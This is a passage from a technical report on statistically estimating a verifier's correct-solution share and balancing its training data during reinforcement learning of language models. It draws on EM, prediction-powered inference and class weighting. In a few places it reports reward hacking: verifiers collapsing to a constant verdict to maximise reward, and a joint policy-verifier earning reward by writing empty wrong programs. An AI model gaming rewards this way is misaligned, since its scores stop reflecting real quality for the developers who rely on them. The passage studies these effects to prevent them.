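For example, the five-score verifier from the section on prior correction was calibrated at a correct share of 0.50 and then judged 1,000 solutions, of which 900 were correct. The developer knows only the first two columns of this table.

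| Original score | Solutions | First pass (guess 0.500) | Second pass (guess 0.738) | Third pass (guess 0.827) | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 78 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 222 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 516 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average | | 0.738 | 0.827 | 0.863 | 0.900 |

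The first pass leaves the scores unchanged because the initial guess equals the source share. Their average, 0.738, is too low because the verifier was trained at the source share. Correcting the scores for a share of 0.738 raises their average to 0.827, and after about ten passes the average is within 0.001 of 0.90. The algorithm stops there because scores corrected for a share of 0.90 also average 0.90.

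The result is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the share that makes the observed scores most probable. The log-likelihood, apart from a constant, is the sum over solutions of

log[a × r / a<sub>S</sub> + (1 − a) × (1 − r) / (1 − a<sub>S</sub>)]

where r is the original score. Each term is the logarithm of a linear function of a, so the sum is concave. Alexandari and colleagues prove this for any number of classes, which means that the algorithm cannot get stuck at a false peak and that any standard convex optimizer will also find the answer.

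In this example, using the verifier's scores instead of only its verdicts reduces the standard error only slightly. With 1,000 solutions, the standard error is 1.5 points for EM, which uses the scores, and 1.6 points for the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which uses the same verifier's verdicts at a cut-off of 0.5.

The disadvantage of EM is that it depends on calibration. If the same verifier were overconfident, with every logit doubled, EM would converge to a correct share of 0.84, or 160 wrong solutions per 1,000 instead of 100. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be 0.90, because doubling the logits moves no score across 0.5 and so leaves the verdicts, TPR and TNR unchanged.

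The developer also has to choose the source share in step 1. Saerens and colleagues used the fraction of correct labels. Alexandari and colleagues use the average of the verifier's scores on source data, because they prove that, when there is no shift, EM returns the starting share only if it equals that average. Platt scaling makes the two values equal on the calibration set, so with a verifier the choice only matters if the developer skips Platt scaling.

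### Comparisons and a newer method

Alexandari and colleagues compared EM with Black Box Shift Estimation and a regularized version of it on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal scans. EM did best overall after bias-corrected calibration. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2020 analysis by Garg, Wu, Balakrishnan and Lipton treats both approaches as ways of matching distributions. In that analysis, Black Box Shift Estimation calibrates through its confusion matrix, while EM needs a separate calibrator, and the calibration must be complete.

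In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced a third method, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (LEIP). It processes the examples once, in order of confidence, instead of repeatedly averaging over all of them. For a verifier, the steps would be as follows.

1. Select the most confident scores. The fraction to select is the smaller of the TPR and the TNR on held-out data.
2. Give each of these solutions its more likely label, and count the labels to get a starting share.
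3. Take the remaining solutions from most to least confident. Correct each score for the current share, give the solution its more likely label and update the share.
4. Correct all the scores for the final share, label every solution again and count.

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits), drawing 50 random class mixes for each setting. They measured the mean squared error of the estimated class weights. The table gives this error in thousandths for CIFAR-10 under the most extreme shifts, with 2,500 held-out images.

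| Calibration | Regularized confusion matrix | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling (a scale and offset per class) | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Calibration barely changes the results of the confusion-matrix method, which beats EM and LEIP when none of the three is calibrated. EM and LEIP need calibration with an offset for each class to beat it, though this ranking depends somewhat on the divisor. When Zhang and colleagues divided by the counted class shares in the held-out data instead of the average scores, EM and LEIP also beat the confusion-matrix method after temperature scaling alone (2.47 and 1.97 against 5.03). Alexandari and colleagues recommend dividing by the average scores instead.

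These experiments don't show that LEIP would work for verifiers. LEIP assumes that a classifier is confident and right about most inputs, as image classifiers are. Verifiers are often much less accurate, and LEIP counts an uncertain solution as wholly correct or wholly wrong. On the five-score example, with perfectly calibrated scores, LEIP estimates the correct share at 0.916, which implies 84 wrong solutions instead of the actual 100. More data would not fix this error. EM doesn't have this bias because it adds up the probabilities.

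Better estimates also did not make the classifiers much better. Correcting the scores for the estimated shares raised accuracy slightly under the most extreme shifts, but it significantly lowered the average recall over the classes. The same thing happened in the five-score example, where prior correction reduced both the number of mistakes and J.

### Evaluations that use a model as the judge

Researchers face the same estimation problem when they use a language model to grade another model's answers and report the fraction accepted as the accuracy. They usually have labels for a small sample. In recent papers, the main alternative to the Rogan–Gladen estimator is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which uses the judge's average error instead of its TPR and TNR. The PPI estimate is the acceptance rate on the unlabelled solutions, plus the share of labelled solutions that are correct, minus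 the share of labelled solutions the judge accepts. If 90% of the labelled solutions are correct and the judge accepts 83% of them all, the correction adds 7 points.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (acceptance rate on unlabelled solutions − acceptance rate on labelled solutions)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's verdicts. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the variances of all these estimators in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Their formulas give the following standard errors for the example verifier at a true share of 0.90, with 200 randomly chosen labelled solutions and 1,000 unlabelled ones, all from the new policy.

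| Estimator | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.6 |
| PPI | 2.6 |
| PPI++ | 1.8 |

Chen and colleagues prove that for any imperfect judge with positive J, PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ reaches the lowest variance possible. In their simulations with a TPR and TNR of 0.60, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. Divekar (2026) reports in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* that adding a model's judgments to 30 human annotations of search results reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50.

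All this assumes that the labelled and unlabelled solutions come from the same distribution, and Chen and colleagues leave label shift to future work. Suppose the labels come from the old policy, which had a correct share of 0.50 and an acceptance rate of 0.55, and the verifier accepts 83% of the new policy's solutions. PPI then gives 0.50 + (0.83 − 0.55), or 0.78, when the true share is 0.90. PPI++ gives a worse estimate, 0.70, because it multiplies the difference in acceptance rates by the λ that minimizes variance at the old share, which is about 0.71.

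Setting λ = 1/J, or 1.43, removes the bias and gives an estimate of 0.90. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ with this λ is algebraically identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimator, so anyone who reuses labels from another policy must divide by J. Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion by simulation. They held the true share at 0.50 and varied the share in the labelled data from 0.25 to 0.75, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

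Their simulation also held the judge's TPR and TNR fixed. Fiedler tested real judges on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. He measured each judge's TPR and TNR on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, then used those rates to estimate the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 69.9% of Gemma's answers, and the corrected estimate was 24.4%. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers.

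Fiedler gives a formula for this bias. If the true rates on the new policy differ from the borrowed ones by ΔTPR and ΔTNR, the estimate is off by

[a × ΔTPR − (1 − a) × ΔTNR] / J

where J is the borrowed value. For an accurate policy the TPR matters most, although a fall in TNR also inflates the estimate. In the running example, a TPR that is 2 points lower than the developer thinks makes the estimated share 2.6 points too low, a large error when only 10% of solutions are wrong.

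On both biology and mathematics questions, and with each of two judges, the raw acceptance rate was closer to Gemma's true accuracy than the corrected estimate was. The correction helped on law questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 33.4%, Mistral Large accepted 72.3% of its answers, and the corrected estimate was 35.1%, although with an interval from 0% to 65%. These results may overstate the risk that the correction makes the estimate worse for a verifier that follows a single policy, because two models from different developers probably differ more than two checkpoints of one training run.

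Fiedler recommends measuring J separately on each policy and not sharing rates between policies if the difference in J is clearly not zero. On biology the difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, so the rates would not be shared under this rule. On mathematics the interval included zero, but the borrowed rates still gave a worse estimate than the raw acceptance rate, so passing this check does not guarantee a good estimate.

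Developers can avoid the problem by labelling some of the new policy's solutions and using PPI++, but the verifier helps less as the policy improves. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the squared correlation between a judge's scores and human labels should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The example verifier's squared correlation is 0.49 when the correct share is 0.50, 0.31 at 0.90 and just under 0.20 at 0.95, although its TPR and TNR stay the same. A verifier that was worth using at the start of training can fail the rule by the end, because so few wrong solutions remain that its false rejections outnumber its correct ones.

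How a developer chooses solutions to label also matters. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI for evaluating AI assumes the choice of samples does not depend on earlier results. A developer who labels only the solutions on which the verifier is unsure needs one of the newer versions of PPI that allow for this kind of selection.

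### A share that keeps changing

During reinforcement learning the correct share changes at every step, so the developer has to keep re-estimating it. Researchers call this problem online label shift. The simplest approach is to apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the verdicts from the last few steps. Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer window provides more solutions but includes older ones.

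The Qwen3-4B-Base run gives a realistic rate of change, although it had an answer checker. Each step produced 1,024 solutions, and over the first 50 steps the correct share rose by about 0.7 points per step, to 41%. If the example verifier had judged those solutions, the errors from sampling and from an out-of-date estimate near the end of that period would have been as follows.

| Steps in the window | Sampling error (points) | Lag (points) | Combined |
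|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two errors. A window of three steps minimizes it here. In general, if s is the sampling error from a single step and d is the change in the share per step, the best window is about (2s<sup>2</sup>/d<sup>2</sup>)<sup>1/3</sup> steps. After step 150 the share levelled off, and even if it had climbed steadily from 50% to 54% by step 460, the best window would have been about 40 steps. A developer who chooses a window at the start of a run and never changes it will therefore have much noisier estimates than necessary at the end.

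These figures treat the solutions as independent. But the eight solutions to each problem tend to be right or wrong together, so the real sampling error is larger and the best window is somewhat longer.

A running average can replace the three-step window, and it doesn't require storing old verdicts. At each step, the developer moves the current estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the estimate from the latest solutions alone. With a fraction of one half, the sampling error and lag in this example are the same as for the three-step window. The developer should average the single-step estimates uncapped, even when they are above 1 or below 0, and cap only the final result. Capping each estimate first would bias the average downwards when the share is close to 1.

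## Reweighting and balancing the training data

Prior correction and the estimators it relies on are applied after the verifier is trained. The share of correct outputs in the training data also affects how the verifier learns, and later correction can't repair some of the resulting damage.

### How a lopsided mix makes a verifier collapse

In *RL Tango* (2025), Zha, Gao and colleagues trained a policy and a verifier together by reinforcement learning, updating the verifier once for every three policy updates. The verifier checked each step of a solution in writing and ended with a verdict. It earned a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the answer checker's label, plus a smaller reward for following the required format. Early in training the policy got most problems wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to answer "incorrect" every time.

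The reward favours this behaviour. At a correct share of 0.07, the example verifier, with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80, gives the right verdict on 81% of solutions, while a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is right on 93%. Accepting a solution raises the expected reward only if its likelihood ratio is greater than the odds that a solution is wrong, which are about 13 at this share. When most solutions are correct, the verifier gains by always answering "correct". A verifier that checks solutions gets a higher reward than either constant answer at shares between these extremes, but this range is narrow if the verifier is weak.

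| TPR | TNR | Always "incorrect" earns more below a share of | Always "correct" earns more above a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A verifier is weakest at the start of training. In the Qwen3-4B-Base run, the share of correct answers took about 50 steps to reach 0.40. For almost all of that time, a verifier trained alongside the policy that accepted 60% of correct answers and rejected 60% of incorrect ones would have received more reward by rejecting everything.

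A verifier can also collapse to a single answer when it trains on stored solutions. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on solutions saved while training a policy. Most of the solutions were wrong, and the verifier tended to answer "False" to all of them. *TIM-PRM* (2025) describes the opposite imbalance in a step verifier for problems with images. Most of its training labels were "Correct", and its developers expected it to learn to give that answer whatever the solution contained.

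GRPO makes the collapsed state hard to leave. In *RL Tango*, each group holds the verdicts on five solutions to one problem. Suppose one solution is correct and the verifier answers "incorrect" to all five. The rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which GRPO turns into −2 for the mistaken verdict and +0.5 for each of the others. These sum to zero, so the group doesn't change the verifier's general leaning towards "incorrect". If all five solutions are wrong, every reward is the same and the group has no effect.

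Collapse does less harm to a verifier that learns from log loss. The section on label shift described a verifier whose only feature was whether a solution checked its own answer. Trained at a share of 0.07, it scores solutions with the feature 0.31 and solutions without it 0.03. At a cut-off of 0.5 it rejects everything, just like a collapsed verifier, but its scores still separate the two groups, and prior correction for a share of 0.50 raises them to 0.86 and 0.31. A verifier that learned to write "incorrect" regardless of the solution has a J of zero, so correction cannot recover any separation.

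### Weighting the two classes

One remedy is to make each solution of the rarer class count for more. LaSeR does this in a loss that it adds to ordinary policy training. The policy is its own verifier there, and its score comes from the probability it gives to one reserved token straight after its solution. Yang and colleagues rescale the logarithm of that probability so that the target is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and they penalize the squared difference. If a batch contains N<sub>c</sub> correct and N<sub>i</sub> incorrect solutions, they multiply the loss on each by

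w<sub>c</sub> = (N<sub>c</sub> + N<sub>i</sub>) / (2N<sub>c</sub>) for a correct solution

w<sub>i</sub> = (N<sub>c</sub> + N<sub>i</sub>) / (2N<sub>i</sub>) for an incorrect one

With 90 correct and 10 wrong solutions, w<sub>c</sub> is 100/180, or 0.56, and w<sub>i</sub> is 100/20, or 5, so each class has a total weight of 50. Yang and colleagues recompute the weights at every training step because the share of correct solutions changes. They trained Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B with and without the weights and found that the weighted version judged the two classes more evenly while the policy's accuracy stayed high. They show this only as training curves.

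The cost of weighting is that the average loss now depends heavily on ten solutions. Statisticians measure this cost by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with the same variance (assuming that the loss varies equally in both classes):

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)<sup>2</sup> / (sum of the squared weights)

For LaSeR's weights, the effective sample size is 100<sup>2</sup> / (90 × 0.556<sup>2</sup> + 10 × 5<sup>2</sup>), or 36. When the weights balance the classes exactly, the formula simplifies to 4N<sub>c</sub>N<sub>i</sub> / (N<sub>c</sub> + N<sub>i</sub>), which is never more than four times the size of the smaller class. A million correct solutions and ten wrong ones would have an effective sample size of 40, compared with 36 for the original hundred solutions. A developer with an accurate policy therefore gains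 almost nothing from more correct solutions.

Zha and colleagues chose a milder correction. They multiply the verifier's advantages (the rewards after GRPO's subtraction and division) by a factor for each class, inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions in that class. If the whole batch, like the group of five above, had four wrong solutions for each correct one, the factor for correct solutions would be twice the factor for wrong ones. The mistaken verdict in that group would then count as −4 against four verdicts at +0.5, so the group would push the verifier away from "incorrect".

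If these factors were weights on a loss, they would replace the odds of a correct solution with their square root. With 90 correct and 10 wrong solutions, the odds would fall from 9 to 3, and the share of correct solutions from 0.90 to 0.75. This is only an analogy, since the factors act on advantages, but it shows how much imbalance the method leaves. The next table gives the comparison for 1,000 solutions.

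| Correct share | Full balancing: weight on each wrong solution | Full balancing: effective sample size | Square-root weights: resulting share | Square-root weights: effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 360 | 0.75 | 800 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 190 | 0.81 | 718 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 40 | 0.91 | 599 |

Square-root weights keep most of the data's value, but when the policy is very accurate, they still reward a weak verifier for accepting everything. Full balancing removes that reward, but when 99% of solutions are correct, it leaves the equivalent of 40 solutions. Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes among the few solutions marked wrong.

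The weights become noisy when errors are rare. LaSeR's batches hold 1,024 solutions, eight for each of 128 problems. When 99% of solutions are correct, a batch has about ten wrong ones, give or take three, so the weight on each would vary between about 39 and 73 from one step to the next. Zha and colleagues smooth their weighting factors with a running average over batches.

Changing the rewards can have the same effect as weighting the classes. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), the verifier is penalized more for accepting a wrong solution than for rejecting a correct one. With equal penalties it accepted too many wrong solutions, and the unequal penalties reduced its false-positive ratio to about 0.6, which is still high. Under the rule from the section on prior correction, doubling the penalty for one type of mistake moves the verifier's best cut-off exactly as far as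 giving a weight of 2 to the class on which it makes that mistake. The two effects multiply, so class weights of 9 to 1 combined with penalties of 2 to 1 act like weights of 18 to 1.

### Drawing equal numbers

The alternative to weighting is to choose which solutions the verifier trains on. At each step, Chen and colleagues collect 1,024 solutions and keep 128, half correct and half wrong. They would discard most of the solutions anyway to save computation, so balancing does not shrink the training batch as long as the step produced at least 64 wrong solutions. Once the policy is right more than about 94% of the time, a step produces fewer than that on average.

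Without that surplus, discarding solutions wastes more data than weighting them. To balance 90 correct solutions and 10 wrong ones, a developer would have to drop 80 of the correct ones. The remaining 20 have an effective sample size of 20, compared with 36 if the developer keeps all 100 and weights them.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions after their verifier collapsed. When a 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 solutions per problem, a majority vote was right 55.7% of the time across five benchmarks. Adding a verifier trained only to imitate written critiques gave 55.5%, no improvement. After reinforcement learning on the balanced data, the verifier raised accuracy to 58.2%. That gain comes from the whole reinforcement learning stage, of which balancing was one part.

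Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, balanced a verifier's training data without an answer key. One model plays both policy and verifier, in these steps:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most frequent answer stands in for the key.
2. As verifier, it judges up to eight of the solutions that gave this answer. If it rejects half of them or more, the whole problem is dropped.
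3. For the wrong class, it takes a solution with the least frequent answer and judges it as many times as it judged solutions in step 2.
4. GRPO rewards the verdict "correct" in step 2 and "incorrect" in step 3, and also trains the model to solve problems and to revise rejected solutions.

Pan and colleagues tested what happens without this design by keeping the majority-vote labels but training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an earlier method for teaching a model to answer, check and revise. The verifier's TPR fell almost to zero and its TNR rose to nearly 100%, so it rejected nearly everything. Accuracy after revision dropped from around 45% to nearly zero, and first-attempt accuracy also broke down. With their own method, training on the same model stayed stable.

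Pan and colleagues attribute the collapse to wrong solutions varying widely, while solutions that reach the majority answer tend to use similar reasoning. In their explanation, a verifier trained on unbalanced data therefore learns the features of wrong solutions and stops recognizing correct ones. But the comparison method also used a different learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization, an older relative of GRPO). The experiment therefore shows that the two changes together prevented the collapse, not how much balancing contributed.

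Their analysis of GRPO suggests why equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions help. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a solution that the verifier accepts with probability p gets an average push on its log-odds of acceptance proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The push is upwards if the solution is correct and downwards if it is wrong. If the verifier accepts correct solutions with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.5, the pushes are in the ratio 0.3 to 0.5, so training on equal numbers concentrates on the wrong solutions, which the verifier judges less accurately.

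Balancing has little effect once a verifier has nearly collapsed. If the verifier accepts correct solutions with probability 0.99 and wrong ones with probability 0.98, the same formula gives pushes of only 0.10 and 0.14. In practice there is usually no push at all, because eight verdicts on a wrong solution will all be "correct" 85% of the time, which gives eight identical rewards and no gradient. Balancing is therefore better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one, and a developer should start it with the first batch.

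*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write programs and to compare its own programs in pairs. Training uses a pair only if at least one of its programs is correct. If the model writes four programs for a problem and one is correct, the three eligible pairs contain equal numbers of correct and wrong programs. If three are correct, all six pairs are eligible and 75% of their members are correct. The rule keeps the share of correct programs at 50% or above however weak the policy is, but it does not stop the share from approaching 100% as the policy improves.

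### Importance weights

The theory behind these remedies is importance weighting. Suppose class c makes up a fraction p(c) of the training data and a fraction q(c) of the solutions that the verifier will judge. Under label shift, the average loss within each class is the same in both places, so the average loss in use is the sum over classes of q(c) times the loss on class c. A developer can reproduce it from the training data by multiplying the loss on each solution by

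w(c) = q(c) / p(c)

Black Box Shift Estimation produces these weights. LaSeR's weights are the special case where the target mix is half correct and half wrong, so correct solutions get a weight of 0.5/0.90 = 0.56 and wrong ones get 0.5/0.10 = 5.

To minimize mistakes on an accurate policy, a developer with balanced data and a target share of 0.90 correct solutions would in theory use the weights from the Black Box Shift Estimation example, 1.8 for correct solutions and 0.2 for wrong ones. A half-and-half target would not minimize mistakes in this case. Developers of verifiers still usually give wrong solutions more weight, because they care more about catching errors or want to prevent a collapse.

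*Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (2025) takes its class weights from King and Zeng's *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), which covers predicting events such as wars. King and Zeng advised researchers to collect all the rare events but only a sample of the ordinary cases. They then corrected the estimated probabilities to match the true frequencies, using either weights or prior correction, which shifts the model's intercept. Verifier training uses weights for the opposite purpose, to balance the classes. In King and Zeng's comparison, prior correction uses the data more efficiently if the model has the right form, but weighting is more reliable if it does not.

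The variance of importance weights grows as one class becomes rare. Balancing weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/(4a(1 − a)) − 1, where a is the share of correct solutions. This variance is 1.8 when a is 0.90 and about 24 when a is 0.99. The effective sample size is the number of solutions divided by 1 plus this variance.

Azizzadenesheli, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, deal with weights that are themselves uncertain. They estimate the weights from a confusion matrix and unlabelled data, with a penalty for moving far from 1, and then shrink them further:

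shrunken weight = 1 + γ × (estimated weight − 1)

γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the data stay unweighted, and at 1 the estimate applies in full, so a developer with few unlabelled solutions should choose a small value. Setting γ to 0.5 for the 90 correct and 10 wrong solutions turns weights of 0.56 and 5 into 0.78 and 3. The resulting share is 0.70 and the effective sample size 69, close to what square-root weights give.

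Shrinking the weights makes most sense when a developer has to estimate the target share. With 1,000 new solutions, the previous section's estimate of 10% wrong solutions had an interval from 6.7% to 13.3%, so the weight on wrong solutions in balanced data could be from 0.13 to 0.27. A developer who chooses a target of one half and counts the classes with an answer checker knows the weights exactly, and would shrink them only to keep a larger effective sample size.

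### Do the weights last?

Class weights can lose their effect as a large network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on tasks such as telling cats from dogs and varied the weights on the two classes. The weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but the effect faded, and networks trained with very different class weights ended up making similar predictions. Penalizing large parameters (L2 regularization) or using batch normalization restored part of the effect, while dropout did not.

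Reweighting has less effect as training goes on if the network can fit all its training labels. On a solution that the network already classifies correctly with a large logit m, log loss is close to e<sup>−m</sup>, so multiplying the loss by a weight w is the same as replacing m with m − log w. A weight of 9 is therefore equivalent to lowering the logit by 2.2. That is a large shift when logits are around 1 but a small one when they have grown to 20, and a network that can fit its labels keeps raising its logits. With LaSeR's squared error, the weights stop having any effect once the network fits every label exactly, because the loss is then zero whatever the weights.

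Later work has qualified the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the Role of Importance Weighting for Deep Learning*, proved that weights do not change the solution that gradient descent approaches on separable data, but do affect how it gets there and how well the result generalizes. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the weights' loss of effect to the exponential tail of log loss, and show that the weights keep their effect with a loss that falls off more slowly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied groups of images in which the background misleads the classifier. They found that for very large networks, discarding examples from the bigger groups, which removes their influence for the rest of training, worked better than giving more weight to the smaller groups.

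How far this applies to a verifier depends on whether it fits its training labels. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs for a single pass over the solutions, and LaSeR and *RL Tango* train on fresh solutions at every step, so the network rarely sees the same solution twice and has little chance to memorize its label. Reweighting should keep working in these cases. Memorization is a greater risk when a developer fine-tunes a large verifier for many passes over a few thousand stored solutions, where drawing equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions is safer.

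### Correcting the scores of a balanced verifier

Balancing the training data is itself a label shift, so a balanced verifier's scores need prior correction with a<sub>S</sub> = 0.50 before a developer uses them as probabilities. For other weights, a<sub>S</sub> is the total weight on correct solutions divided by the total weight on all solutions.

A mistake about this share makes the corrected scores wrong. Suppose a developer used square-root weights on a loss when the policy was right 90% of the time, so a<sub>S</sub> is 0.75, and the policy's accuracy hasn't changed since. The correction multiplies the odds by 9/3, so a score of 0.70 becomes 0.875. A developer who assumed full balancing would multiply by 9 and get 0.95, and one who assumed no correction was needed would keep 0.70.

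Full balancing has the advantage that a<sub>S</sub> stays at 0.50 however far the policy moves, provided the developer rebalances at every step. With square-root weights, a<sub>S</sub> rises from 0.22 when 7% of solutions are correct to 0.50 when half are, so the finished verifier has learned from a mixture of these shares. *TIM-PRM* adds the average loss over solutions without errors to w times the average loss over solutions with at least one error, where w is greater than 1. Read literally, this formula already counts the two kinds equally when w is 1, so any larger value makes solutions with errors, the rarer kind, dominate. The share of solutions without errors after weighting is then 1/(1 + w).

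An uncorrected balanced verifier can still be useful for verdicts. LaSeR accepts a solution if its score is above 0.5. On balanced data, this rule accepts solutions whose features are more common among correct solutions than among wrong ones, which maximizes J. To make the fewest mistakes instead, the developer would set the cut-off at 1 − a<sub>T</sub>, or 0.17 for a policy that is right 83% of the time.

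The same calculation applies to systems that decide whether to answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues' system abstains if the average score of its chosen answer is below a fixed threshold. They award +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above one half. Their 7-billion-parameter policy was right 84.2% of the time on MATH-500 and 23.2% on the 2024 AIME. If the scores were probabilities calibrated on balanced data, the best thresholds would be about 0.16 for MATH-500 and 0.77 for the AIME, so one threshold could not suit both.

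Prior correction needs scores that behave like probabilities, and some training rewards prevent this. Singh and colleagues found that their verifier tended to give every program a safe middle score, so they give a reward only if the score is within 0.2 of the truth, where 1 means correct and 0 means wrong. If a program has a 70% chance of being correct, a score of 1 gets an average reward of 0.7, a score of 0 gets 0.3 and a score of 0.7 gets nothing. The verifier therefore does best by reporting certainty in the more likely answer, and its score no longer shows that the chance was 70%. The developer can still treat such a score as a correct-or-incorrect verdict and use the verifier's precision at the new share of correct programs instead.

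### Which wrong solutions get in

The rule for selecting a balanced set often changes which wrong solutions the set contains, as well as how many. LaSeR's weights leave the wrong solutions in their natural proportions. CoVerRL draws its wrong class from the least frequent answer, so that class consists of unusual mistakes and has few of the wrong answers that many solutions share.

The reason for this choice is that, without an answer key, the second most frequent answer might be right, while an answer that appears once in 32 attempts is very probably wrong. But the errors a verifier most needs to catch are often the popular ones, which also survive a majority vote. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Pan and colleagues found that their verifier, used as a filter, removed only about 22% of wrong majority answers at the start of training and nearly 50% by the end, while discarding about 5% of right ones.

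Suppose 60 of every 100 wrong solutions give a popular wrong answer and 40 give a one-off answer, and a verifier rejects 50% of the popular wrong answers and 90% of the one-off ones. Its TNR is 0.90 on a training set whose wrong solutions all give one-off answers, but 0.66 on the policy's real errors. With a TPR of 0.90 and a correct share of 0.50, the developer would expect a precision of 0.90 but get 0.73. Prior correction cannot fix this because it adjusts only the correct share, which is already right, while the error is in p(z | c = 0).

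Pan and colleagues also tried choosing the wrong solution at random from all those that disagreed with the majority. Averaged over four benchmarks, first-attempt accuracy was about one point lower and accuracy after revision was 0.3 points lower, so they call the two rules comparable. However, the random rule still excludes the majority answer when that answer is wrong, and they measured the policy's accuracy, not the verifier's TNR on popular errors.

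Other selection rules have similar effects. Yang, Guo and colleagues kept only cases where the policy was right less than 60% of the time, to give more attention to correct answers that few solutions reach. This shifts both the correct and incorrect examples towards hard problems. *V1* requires each pair to contain a correct program, which leaves out every error on problems the policy never solves. The common practice of removing problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect also leaves out these errors.

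Singh and colleagues disallowed pairs of two wrong programs because their model could earn the verifier's reward on them by writing empty programs, which are easy to recognize as wrong. The model could do this because it was both policy and verifier. Its TNR on those pairs would have been high even if it had not become better at judging wrong programs.

A developer can detect such effects by setting aside a random sample of the current policy's wrong solutions before any selection and measuring the TNR on it. If it is well below the TNR on the balanced training data, the selection rule has changed the mix of wrong solutions, and the developer should use the lower figure in the formulas for precision and the estimated share.

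## When the correct share differs from problem to problem

The formulas so far use one correct share for all problems. But a policy solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and training improves it more on some problems than on others. If a(x) is the fraction of the policy's solutions to problem x that are correct, the overall share a is the average of a(x) over the problems.

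These shares can differ widely. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, examined two models that had each made ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks. The ten attempts either all succeeded or all failed on 59% of the tasks for one model and 65% for the other. If every task had the same chance of success, between 0.25 and 0.75, the expected share of such tasks would be at most 6%.

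With a(x) in place of a, the odds form of Bayes' rule becomes

p(c = 1 | x, z) / p(c = 0 | x, z) = [p(z | x, c = 1) / p(z | x, c = 0)] × [a(x) / (1 − a(x))]

The first factor is the evidence from this solution. The second depends only on the problem and the policy, so a verifier can learn it without checking any solutions. A calibrated verifier should use both.

### Scoring well by judging the problem

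Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two coding tasks, one that an agent solved in nine out of ten attempts and another that it solved in one out of ten. A verifier that accepts every solution to the first task and rejects every solution to the second has a TPR and a TNR of 0.90, so its J is 0.80. This verifier has a higher J than the example verifier, which has a J of 0.70, without reading any of the solutions.

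The verifier gives every candidate for a task the same verdict, so its J is zero within either task. For the same reason, it cannot help best-of-N selection and produces no gradient as a reward for GRPO.

The usual way of computing the area under the ROC curve hides this weakness. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the area into two parts:

pooled area = λ × area within problems + (1 − λ) × area between problems

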